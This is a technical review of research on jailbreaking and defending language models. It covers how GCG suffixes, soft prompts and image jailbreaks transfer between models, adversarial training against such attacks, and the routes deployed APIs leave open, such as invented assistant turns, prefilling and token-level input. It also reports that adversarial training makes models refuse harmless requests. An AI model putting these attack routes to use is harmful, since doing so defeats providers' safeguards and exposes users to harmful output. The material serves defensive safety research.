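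The diffusion model produced ordinary text only when the attack's loss also penalised high perplexity. Removing this penalty raised the average perplexity on Llama-3-8B from 78 to 949 and lowered the success rate with the filter on from 85% to 17%. The filter averages perplexity over the whole prompt, and Jain and colleagues found that adapted attacks passed such a filter much more easily than a windowed one. A windowed filter might therefore catch more of the new prompts.

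Rewriting the whole prompt can change its meaning, and a model may comply because the new request is milder. That counts as a success only if the judge ignores the original request. To check for this, Turbal and colleagues also scored the replies with StrongREJECT, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3-8B, the new attack averaged 0.72 and PAIR 0.14. On Qwen2.5-7B, AutoDAN averaged 0.81 and the new attack 0.78, although AutoDAN had fewer successes under the HarmBench judge.

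## Experiments on whether attacks carry over to other models

Text has an advantage over embeddings because anyone can type the same string into any model. An embedding's meaning depends on the model that learned it, and another model may not accept a vector of that size. Llama-3.1-8B's embeddings have twice as many dimensions as Llama-3.2-1B's, so neither model can take a vector made for the other.

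An attacker who can't search for adversarial inputs on the target model directly can use a transfer attack. They search on a model they can run, called the source, and then try the result on the target.

### A proof for two equivalent networks

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, use a simple case to explain why the two kinds of attack should transfer differently. Network A turns an input $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$ of $H$ numbers and outputs $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $w$ is a fixed vector of weights. Network B uses the vector $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^\top w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The matrix cancels out:

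$$(Q^\top w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w\cdot\phi(x).$$

The networks therefore give the same output for every input, including every attacked input, so an attack on the input transfers exactly.

Now suppose the attacker adds a vector $\delta$ to the internal representation. Network A's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$, while network B's changes by

$$(Q^\top w)\cdot\delta = w\cdot Q\delta.$$

The perturbation $\delta$ changes the outputs of models A and B by the same amount only if $w\cdot Q\delta = w\cdot\delta$. Take $w = (1, 0)$ and $\delta = (1, 0)$, which raises A's output by 1. If $Q$ is a quarter turn, $Q\delta$ is $(0, 1)$ and B's output doesn't change. If $Q$ is a half turn, B's output falls by 1.

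With many dimensions, a random rotation almost always has nearly the same effect as the quarter turn. Gupta and colleagues give the attacker the most harmful $\delta$ of a given length, which points along $w$. The fraction of the harm that reaches network B is then the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. Half of all random rotations make the attack push in the wrong direction, and the average size of the fraction, ignoring its sign, is about

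$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

For $H = 4{,}096$, this is about 1.2%. The chance that a tenth or more of the harm transfers, in either direction, is at most about 3 in a billion.

The result limits only attacks of a fixed size. In this linear example, an attacker could make $\delta$ 80 times longer and often do serious harm to network B, provided the direction happened to be right. Input attacks transfer perfectly here because the networks are assumed to compute the same function. Real models don't, so experiments are needed to show how well text attacks transfer between them.

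### Soft prompts and fine-tuned copies

Gupta and colleagues first tested the idea on ten image classifiers that differed only in the random seed used for training. They optimised a change to the pixels, or to the numbers at one internal layer, to make the classifiers choose a particular wrong label. The pixel attacks worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers that weren't used in the optimisation. The internal attacks mostly failed on those classifiers, although attacks on an early layer occasionally transferred. Both kinds of attack are continuous, so being continuous isn't enough to stop an attack from transferring.

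The language-model experiments used soft prompts, which are learned vectors placed before the request. Each soft prompt had 80 embeddings and was optimised on AdvBench to make one model comply with many harmful requests. The eight models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, were divided into three groups. Models within a group had the same embedding size, so a soft prompt optimised on one could be used on the others. With five random seeds per model, the soft prompts almost never made another model in the group more harmful.

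The soft prompts' success on the source model also varied greatly between seeds, which Gupta and colleagues list as a limitation. A soft prompt that fails on its source model can't test transfer, but others worked well on their source model and still failed on other models. Gupta and colleagues compared the soft prompts with the GCG suffixes of 2023, which other researchers had tested on different models with a different measure of success. They did not run a text attack on the same eight models.

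Soft prompts transferred between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 models including the original. Many soft prompts worked as well on another of these models as on the one used to find them.

For the same 100 texts, the internal vectors of fine-tuned copies had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. The average between independently developed models was below 0.05. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), was above 0.99 for the copies but also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs.

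The proof shows why CKA is a poor predictor of whether an embedding attack will transfer. The attack needs the two models' coordinates to match, but CKA only compares the similarities among one model's vectors with those among the other's, and a rotation leaves these similarities unchanged. If $Q$ were a random rotation, networks A and B would have a CKA of 1, yet almost none of the harm would transfer.

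### Why jailbreak images behave like internal attacks

Image jailbreaks have transferred poorly between models in experiments, although text jailbreaks do transfer and an attacker can upload the same picture to any model that accepts images. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models. Their images always jailbroke the models they were optimised against but almost never any others, even when the models shared a language model or an image encoder. Optimising one image against eight models at once didn't help. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) found the same problem in Chameleon models, which process images and text together from the start.

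Attacks again transferred only between closely related models. Three models started from the same weights as the source but were trained on additional data. On these, the image raised a score for harmful and useful replies from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source. Attacking eight very similar models together gave almost complete transfer to a ninth, except when the ninth model's connector, the layer between the image encoder and the language model, had been trained in a separate first stage.

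Gupta and colleagues trace the failures to this connector, which they call a projector. Each model learns its own projector, so the same pixels produce different vectors at the language model's input. Across 100 ordinary pictures, no two models had similar input vectors, but by the final layer, models built on the same language model represented the pictures very similarly. When the researchers skipped the projector and optimised the vectors just after it, using only the language model, the attacks transferred.

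This result is good evidence about the projector, but the theorem doesn't predict it. An image is an input, so by the proof's definitions a pixel attack should transfer between models that compute the same function. Gupta and colleagues instead treat text as the input and images as changes to the language model's internal vectors. That is reasonable for these models, but it depends on the finding that separately trained projectors produce different outputs for the same image.

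The search method may also partly explain why earlier jailbreak images failed to transfer. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports jailbreak images that do transfer. It attributes the earlier failures to a loss that changes sharply with small changes to the image, which lets the search overfit to the source model. Its attack restricts the images the search can produce and uses a smoother loss.

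### The dispute over GCG suffixes

The strongest early evidence for text transfer came from the original GCG paper. Zou and colleagues optimised single suffixes against 25 requests and up to four open models at once, all from the Vicuna and Guanaco families, then tried them on commercial models with 388 new requests:

| Target | Plain request | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
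| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

These models split text into tokens differently, so a suffix can still work on a model with a different tokenizer. But Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies, which makes it partly a copy of GPT-3.5, and Zou and colleagues suggest that this may explain the high success rate on GPT-3.5. They also found that a longer search can reduce transfer. The success rate on other models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, while the loss on the source models levelled off.

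Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the procedure and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. They subtracted each model's success rate on plain requests to isolate the suffix's effect. Suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco had an average effect of zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B, all of which had been trained on preferences (comparisons between better and worse replies). Meade and colleagues reproduced the result on GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4, which OpenAI may have changed in the meantime.

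Suffixes optimised on preference-trained models didn't transfer reliably either, even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. This is weaker evidence, because many of those searches had also failed on the model they were run on. For example, suffixes that GCG optimised directly on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised the success rate by an average of only 4 percentage points after up to 24 hours of search.

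Models trained only to imitate safe answers were much easier to break. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned a base Llama 2 on conversations that included Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain requests on average, and the original gave none, but GCG broke the fine-tuned model within a few steps.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests also found large differences between targets. Eddoubi and colleagues exchanged GCG prompts among five models, counting a success if the tokens worked either before or after the request:

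| Target | Tokens optimised on the target | Tokens optimised on another model |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 97–99% | 52–73% |
| Mistral-7B | 80–94% | 31–59% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 12–15% | 12–28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46–61% | 0–5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 36–41% | 0–1% |

A failed transfer attack is poor evidence that a model is robust. Suffixes found by attacking other models almost never work on Qwen2.5, but a direct search against it succeeds about half the time.

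The high success rates on Vicuna may not show much about transfer. Prefixes optimised on the four other models succeeded there between 48% and 54% of the time. This range is so narrow that perhaps almost any gibberish before a request would work about as well, which a test with random tokens could settle.

The most favourable recent results for transfer come from Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*. They optimised suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 20 HarmBench requests and tested them on 200 others. Suffixes from ordinary GCG succeeded 43.7% of the time on Llama itself, 72.2% on Qwen2-7B, 44.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 5.8% on Gemma-7B. Their search, which follows several short runs instead of one long one, raised the rate to 56.7% on Gemini but only 7.2% on Gemma.

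Unlike Meade and colleagues, they don't subtract successes on plain requests, so these rates may overstate what the suffixes added. That could partly explain why Qwen2-7B did badly here when Qwen2.5-7B resisted nearly every transferred suffix in the other test. The models and requests also differ, and a suffix that has to work on 20 requests may transfer better than one made for a single request.

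For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, the available evidence concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, surrounded such instructions with GCG tokens optimised on Qwen3-4B. They kept only cases in which the attack had worked at least sometimes on that model. The table separates tokens made for one task from tokens meant to work on many:

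| Target | Tokens for one task | Tokens for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Some of the success within the Qwen family may come from the instruction itself, because a plain instruction without optimised tokens worked about a quarter of the time in one of the four test environments and a fifth of the time in another. The low rates on GPT-5 and Claude are fairly strong evidence against simple transfer from this one small model. They don't rule out transfer from a larger or more similar source model, and jailbreaks might behave differently from injections.

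### What makes a suffix transfer

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked inside four chat models to find out why adversarial suffixes transfer, using 10,000 GCG suffixes for each model. They computed each model's refusal direction by subtracting its average internal vector for harmless prompts from its average for harmful ones. Earlier research had shown that adding this vector can make a model refuse a harmless request, and subtracting it can make the model comply with a harmful one.

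Suffixes that pushed a request's vector strongly against the refusal direction were the most likely to work on other requests. Requests whose vectors started less far along that direction were easier to break. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen2.5 than suffixes from Qwen2.5 did on Llama 3.2, so a suffix found on a model that is harder to attack may work better on other models.

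A string can have this effect in two models even if their refusal directions are numerically unrelated, because each model computes its own internal vectors from the text. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) supports this view with 20 open models. It measured similarity by checking whether prompts that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. Like CKA, this measure doesn't depend on the coordinates. Strong jailbreaks transferred more predictably between more similar models, and no very similar pair had low transfer. This kind of similarity can therefore help text attacks transfer, though it doesn't help an attacker with a fixed embedding.

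## Experiments that train models on continuous attacks and test them on text

Adversarial training repeats two steps. An inner attack changes a training input to make the model misbehave, and an outer update changes the model's weights so that it behaves well on the attacked input. In symbols, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in T(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

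where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $T(x)$ is the perturbation set and $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the model's output differs from the desired output $y$. The attack has to run throughout training, because an input that broke the earlier weights may not break the new ones.

In adversarial training on images, the attack on each training example takes a few gradient steps. A GCG attack on text takes about 257,000 forward passes per run, so attacking 10,000 training examples would take more than 2.5 billion.

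*HarmBench* (2024) introduced R2D2, a training method that reduces the computation needed for token attacks by continuing earlier attacks instead of restarting them at each training step. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 requests with their attacks. At each training step it improves the attacks on eight requests with five GCG steps each, and it renews a fifth of the pool every 50 training steps. GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and the similar TAP.

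### Training on shifted embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the token search with an attack on embeddings. They first called their method C-AdvUL, and later papers call it CAT, for continuous adversarial training. Each training example consists of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $\hat y$ and a safe reply $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that". Training goes as follows:

1. The inner attack shifts the embedding of every token in $x$ in the direction that makes $\hat y$ more probable. It does this ten times and keeps each shift within a ball of radius $\epsilon$.
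2. The outer update makes $y$ more probable on the shifted embeddings and $\hat y$ less probable.
3. The same update also trains the model on ordinary conversations, with seven of these for each harmful example.

Leaving out the weights on the terms, the loss is

$$-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u),$$

where $x_u$ and $y_u$ come from the ordinary conversations. Without the last term, a model can satisfy the other two by refusing everything. Xhonneux and colleagues also sharply weaken the first two terms once they are low enough, because models that kept optimising them stopped answering harmless requests.

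A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with its original version $f_0$ through

$$h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}-\log\frac{f_0(y\mid x)}{f_0(\hat y\mid x)}$$

and minimises $(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$. With $\beta=0.25$, the target is $h=2$. Under attack, the odds of the safe reply over the harmful one should then be $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the original model's odds without an attack. Going beyond the target raises the loss again, so the model has no reason to drift further.

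One inner attack takes 20 forward and backward passes, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2 needs 299 times as many passes over a whole training run. Their count assumes that R2D2 runs for 2,000 steps with 32 attacked requests in each, while *HarmBench* describes 500 steps with eight. The training times in *MIXAT* (2025) suggest a smaller difference. R2D2 took 16 hours on eight GPUs and CAT took 6 hours 40 minutes on two, so R2D2 used about ten times as many GPU-hours.

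Xhonneux and colleagues attacked the models with text before and after CAT, using 40 HarmBench requests, so one request is worth 2.5 percentage points:

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% |
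| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

(Their results label the trained Zephyr model CAPO, but the text and the training settings show that it is CAT.)

The perturbations are responsible for the gain against GCG. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO's training without any attack, GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3. With the attack, it fell by 52.5 points on Gemma and 25 on Phi-3. The inner attack doesn't have to be well optimized, since training Gemma with a single large step worked at least as well as training it with ten smaller ones.

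CAT, however, had little effect on PAIR attacks against Mistral and none on those against Phi-3. Embedding attacks with no limit on distance still broke every trained model, so these models are far from robust to arbitrary embeddings.

Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the continuous attack and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what four data points would produce, so this is weak evidence for using one attack to predict the other.

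*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) moves the inner attack deeper into the network. It treats the model as one function that turns text into internal vectors and another that turns those vectors into output, and it perturbs the vectors by a limited amount. These perturbations are even further from anything a user can type. The outer update again favours a harmless completion over a harmful one.

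### Why training on non-text could help against text

CAT perturbs each token's embedding within a small ball that probably contains no other token's embedding, so the model trains on harmful requests whose vectors no user could produce by entering text. The trained model then resists adversarial suffixes that were absent from its training data.

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, from April 2026, Fu and Wang explain this with a much simpler system. A prompt consists of $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ of an unknown linear function, followed by a new $x$ whose $y$ the model must predict. The model is a transformer with linear attention and an embedding matrix $W$. During training, the attacker shifts every embedded example by up to $\epsilon$. During testing, the attacker shifts the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$ before they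 are embedded, which stands in for a suffix attack. They prove that the trained model's expected error under the test attack is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1),$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, which measure how much it stretches different directions. For a given $W$, a larger $\epsilon$ in training lowers the bound on attacks against the input.

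To see why, suppose every $x$ is a single number with variance 1, $W=1$ and $N$ is large. The formula for the trained model then reduces to the ordinary estimate multiplied by $1/(1+\epsilon^2)$. With $\epsilon=1$, an attacker who tampers with the examples moves the prediction half as far. Training has made the model less sensitive to every shift, so it does not matter whether the embeddings used in training correspond to real inputs. But the prediction without an attack is also half as large as it should be, so the added robustness reduces accuracy.

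Much of this may not carry over to a chat model. The proof assumes a particular starting point for the weights, embeddings with no more dimensions than the inputs, and a surrogate loss that is an upper bound on the real one. A falling upper bound also doesn't prove that the error falls. More importantly, the theory covers an attacker who shifts real-valued inputs by a limited distance, not one who swaps tokens or rewords a request.

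The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Fu and Wang trained six models with CAT and attacked each with six text attacks, using 100 harmful requests and five replies to each attacked prompt. CAT lowered the success rate in 35 of the 36 combinations. The last column gives how often a judge preferred the model's answers to ordinary instructions over those of an older model:

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Preferred on ordinary instructions |
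|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

The bound suggests that very large and very small singular values are both harmful, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on their spread. On Vicuna this raised the last column from 36.7% to 65.1%, while GCG's success rate rose only from 12.6% to 16.4%. On Llama-3.1 it lowered the last column to 29.7%. These runs are a poor test of the theory because Fu and Wang also cut the weight of the adversarial loss to a fifth of its value in ordinary CAT. That change could by itself explain the better answers on Vicuna.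 Making the penalty five times stronger had no consistent effect.

### Adding rewritten requests

CAT's uneven results against PAIR fit an argument by Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They argue that a model can fail because training didn't find the worst point near a request, or because no training request resembled the one it now faces. Continuous attacks address only the first problem. Rephrasing a request in the past tense or translating it into another language moves it far outside every perturbation ball used in training.

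*MIXAT* tested a remedy in 2025. A language model first rewrites the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, and the embedding attack is then applied to the rewritten version. Half of the training batches use this combined attack, and the other half apply the embedding attack to the original request. The results below are for Zephyr-7B on 40 HarmBench requests. Under "Any attack", a request counts as broken if at least one of seven tests succeeded, including the plain request. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered.

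| Training | GCG | PAIR | Persuasion | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 (GCG suffixes) | 0% | 7.5% | 65% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT (shifted embeddings) | 5% | 42.5% | 40% | 70% | 50.8% |
| Rewritten requests only | 55% | 15% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 2.5% | 5% | 0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

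Training on rewritten requests protected the model against rewriting but left it vulnerable to GCG. Training on shifted embeddings did roughly the opposite. These results are the best evidence that continuous training helps against text attacks, but only to a limited extent. It seems to teach the model to keep refusing familiar requests that have been perturbed, and it helps much less when requests are phrased in a new way.

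Combining the two kinds of attack worked better than alternating between them, which left 22.5% of requests open to at least one attack. The attacks also had to be updated as the model trained. Generating them all in advance, on the model before adversarial training, raised the share of requests open to at least one attack from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B. Adding GCG suffixes made training take about eight times as long on the same hardware.

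Two papers disagree about whether the R2D2 model or the CAT model resists PAIR better. In the tests by Xhonneux and colleagues, PAIR broke R2D2 60% of the time (their text says 40%) and CAT 10% of the time. *MIXAT* tested the released versions of both models and reports the opposite order, with 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for CAT. The two tests may have used different attacker models or numbers of tries, so a single PAIR result is weak evidence about which training method is better.

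The results of latent adversarial training were also hard to reproduce. At least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests against the released Llama-3-8B model, but on 67.5% against the version the researchers trained with the public code.

### Where continuous training did not help

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses prompt injection, where an AI agent should ignore instructions planted in what it reads and finish the user's task. It sets out to improve Meta-SecAlign, a defence that trains a model on fixed injection templates with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO teaches a model to prefer one reply to another while staying close to a reference model, here the undefended original.

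They changed both the attacks and the loss. For each of 19,157 training examples, a language model proposed injections, a judge scored the replies, and the search kept the best of 240 tries against the current weights. This took 18 hours on 16 data-centre GPUs for Llama-3.1-8B. The new loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_{inj})}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x_{clean})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x_{inj})}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x_{clean})}\right),$$

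where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_0$ is the original model, $y_w$ is the reply that ignores the injection and $y_l$ the reply that obeys it. In ordinary DPO, the original model also receives the injected input $x_{inj}$. That ties the new model to behaviour that is already insecure. Giving the original model the clean input removes the tie.

They then reused the injections found on Llama to train Qwen3.6-27B. In a test on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, an attacker had 800 attempts at each of 80 pairs of user tasks and injected tasks. The attacker succeeded on 8.8% of pairs (seven) against the new model, 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign and 81.3% against the undefended model.

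Before settling on text attacks, they tried a continuous inner attack, which they describe in their Appendix C.3. They inserted ten trainable vectors into each injection, starting from the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and". The vectors went into random gaps, between sentences or at the end, and the attack optimised them for five or ten steps before each DPO update. None of the six configurations beat training on fixed text:

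| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed injections | Search with 800 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 100% |
| Fixed text, DPO | 1.8% | 89.1% |
| Continuous attacks, DPO (six versions) | 2.2–7.0% | not tested |
| Searched text, DPO | 2.3% | 29.2% |
| Searched text, new loss | 1.4% | 12.3% |

With ten attack steps, the continuous versions also lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 46.7% with fixed text to between 25.9% and 40.4%. With five steps, accuracy stayed above 45%, but injections succeeded more often.

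### Explaining the disagreement

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of test attack. Chen, Peng and colleagues tested the continuous versions only against fixed injections, which can't detect the kind of robustness they were looking for. On that test, training on searched text with DPO also looks slightly worse than training on fixed text, with attack success of 2.3% against 1.8%, yet it cut the success of the 800-attempt search from 89.1% to 29.2%. The fixed test was more misleading on Qwen, where the success rate of fixed injections rose from 2.9% to 5.5% while the search's fell from 93.7% to 60.9%. The continuous versions might have done well or badly against the search, so their loss of general ability is the stronger argument against them.

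The loss may matter too. With searched text, switching from DPO to the new loss cut the search's success rate by more than half on Llama and from 60.9% to 13.3% on Qwen. The continuous trials used only DPO. CAPO already has something like the new loss's main feature, since its original model receives the request without the perturbation. Xhonneux and colleagues report that training became unstable when the original model received the perturbation too.

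Where the perturbations are placed is another possible explanation. CAT shifts the vectors of the harmful request, while the six configurations added new vectors among the injection's unchanged words. A model trained that way might learn to recognize an attack by these unusual vectors, which typed injections don't contain.

Continuous training could also be less useful for some tasks than others. A request for malware is harmful wherever it appears, but an agent should obey "send this file" from the user and ignore it in a web page. Training on small shifts to the words doesn't teach that distinction. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found something similar in models that rank or score texts. Training on inserted content protected them against inserted content, but training on embedding shifts or token swaps did not do so reliably. The kind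 of edit mattered more there than whether it was continuous.

But the task can't be the whole explanation, because continuous training has worked against prompt injection. Penman (2026), in *Semantic Overlays*, left a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model unchanged and trained small add-on networks that adjust its internal vectors wherever the text comes from an untrusted source. GCG broke this defence on 72% of 50 items before the networks were trained against an embedding attacker, and on 14% after 300 steps of that training. The attacker could shift the embeddings of the injection itself by up to twice the average embedding norm. Training on stored GCG attacks did not generalise to new ones.

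Penman's result suggests that placement and the test attack matter more than the task, but his experiment differs from the six configurations in too many ways to settle the question. A direct test would shift the injection's own embeddings, use the new loss and then run the 800-attempt search.

### The cost in refused requests

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so part of any gain in robustness may come from the model refusing more readily. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". The harmful training requests are mostly blunt commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse requests phrased that way. It answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless commands.

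Standard ability tests can miss refusals of harmless questions because they usually leave out the chat template. With the template, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions and Zephyr trained with CAT refused 217, while the model without adversarial training refused none. After CAT, Zephyr still answered nearly all of 40 simple commands, but Phi-3 answered 65% of them.

The answer rate fell more for harmless requests that sound dangerous. Zephyr answered about half of them after CAT and 74% after MixAT. Llama-3-8B answered 98% before adversarial training, 48.4% after CAT and 40% after MixAT. A developer would have to weigh this drop against the fall in successful attacks, and it would probably be unacceptable for a general-purpose assistant.

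Pushing attack success to zero can make a model refuse more harmless requests. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, gave more weight to the training examples on which the embedding attack did the most damage. On Llama-3-8B, one version of their method cut average attack success across four tests, including GCG and AutoDAN, to 0%, but the model answered only 65% of simple harmless requests. Another version had an average attack success of 4.5% and left the model about as useful as ordinary CAT does.

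The SecPO models show no such loss. Qwen's average score on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following was 88.9% before training and 89.1% after, and it completed 71.7% of the harmless agent tasks in AgentDyn both times. The training target probably explains the difference. CAT trains the model to refuse when attacked, whereas the correct response to an injection is to carry on with the user's task.

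## What deployed systems accept and how they are attacked

An attack that works in a laboratory threatens a deployed system only if someone can send it to that system. For each kind of access, the table lists what an attacker can change and the experiments that come closest to that access.

| Access | Who has it | What the attacker can change | Main limits | Closest experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
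| Chat window | Anyone with an account | Characters in their own messages | Chat template, system prompt, filters, number of tries, bans | Typed suffixes, typos, rewritten requests, Best-of-N |
| Programming interface that takes strings | Developers with an account | All message text, including the system prompt and invented earlier replies | Role markers, filters, price per try, bans | The same, plus fake earlier turns |
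| Interface that takes token numbers | Users of a few older hosted models | Any sequence of tokens | Small choice of models | Token attacks without a reachability check, AdvTok |
| Interface that continues a started answer | Users of some older Claude models and of self-hosted models | The first words of the reply | Errors on newer Claude models | Prefilling |
| Image or audio upload | Users of models that accept these files | Pixels or sound samples | The encoder, no gradients from closed models | Image attacks and their transfer |
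| Document that an agent reads | Anyone who can send an email or post a page | Text in one document, sometimes in one field | Chat template, the user's own instructions, filters, little feedback | Prompt injection, fluent attacks |
| Server that takes embeddings | Users whom the operator trusts | Input vectors | The operator's settings | Unconstrained embeddings |
| Downloaded weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Everything, including the weights | Computing power | Unconstrained embeddings, fine-tuning |

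### What the providers' interfaces take in

The main providers' current developer APIs accept text and files. Anthropic's *Create a Message* describes requests containing text and images, OpenAI's *Create a model response* also includes other files, and Google's *Text generation* lists text, images, video and audio. None of these inputs lets a developer send a chosen embedding.

A developer still controls more text than someone at a chat window. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues assumed that an attacker could change neither the chat markers nor the earlier conversation. Developers still can't change the markers, but they can send the whole conversation with each request and write both sides of it. OpenAI presumes that messages labelled as the assistant's came from the model. Google's *Generate content with the Gemini API* describes a similar label for inserting the model's messages. An attacker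 can therefore invent a conversation in which the model has already agreed to help. The invented conversation is ordinary text, but it gives the attacker many more token positions to fill than a 20-token suffix does.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, checks for some edits to the conversation history. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request fails if a developer changes the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message and then sends back reasoning that the model produced after that point. Anthropic introduced the check to hinder distillation, the training of another model on Claude's output. It probably does little against jailbreaks, because a conversation invented from scratch contains no earlier reasoning to check.

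Developers have lost one strong form of access, the ability to write the start of the model's reply themselves (prefilling). Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended prefilling for controlling the format of a reply or keeping a character consistent in role-play. By mid-2026, Anthropic listed seven models that reject it, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 rejects it too. A reply in OpenAI's developer forum thread *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message* says the company doesn't allow such continuations, though a forum reply is weaker evidence than documentation.

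On Llama-3-8B, prefilling did slightly better than an embedding attack. That result applies to anyone who runs Llama, but an attacker can't prefill responses from the newest Claude models.

OpenAI's older *Create completion* interface still accepts a prompt as a list of token numbers, for three models: gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, davinci-002 and babbage-002. If the server passes the numbers on unchanged, a user could send the token "peng" followed by the token "uin", or one of AdvTok's unusual splits. The interface also returns log probabilities for up to five of the most likely next tokens, which a search without gradients can use as a score. These models are old, so this exception is weak evidence about current ones.

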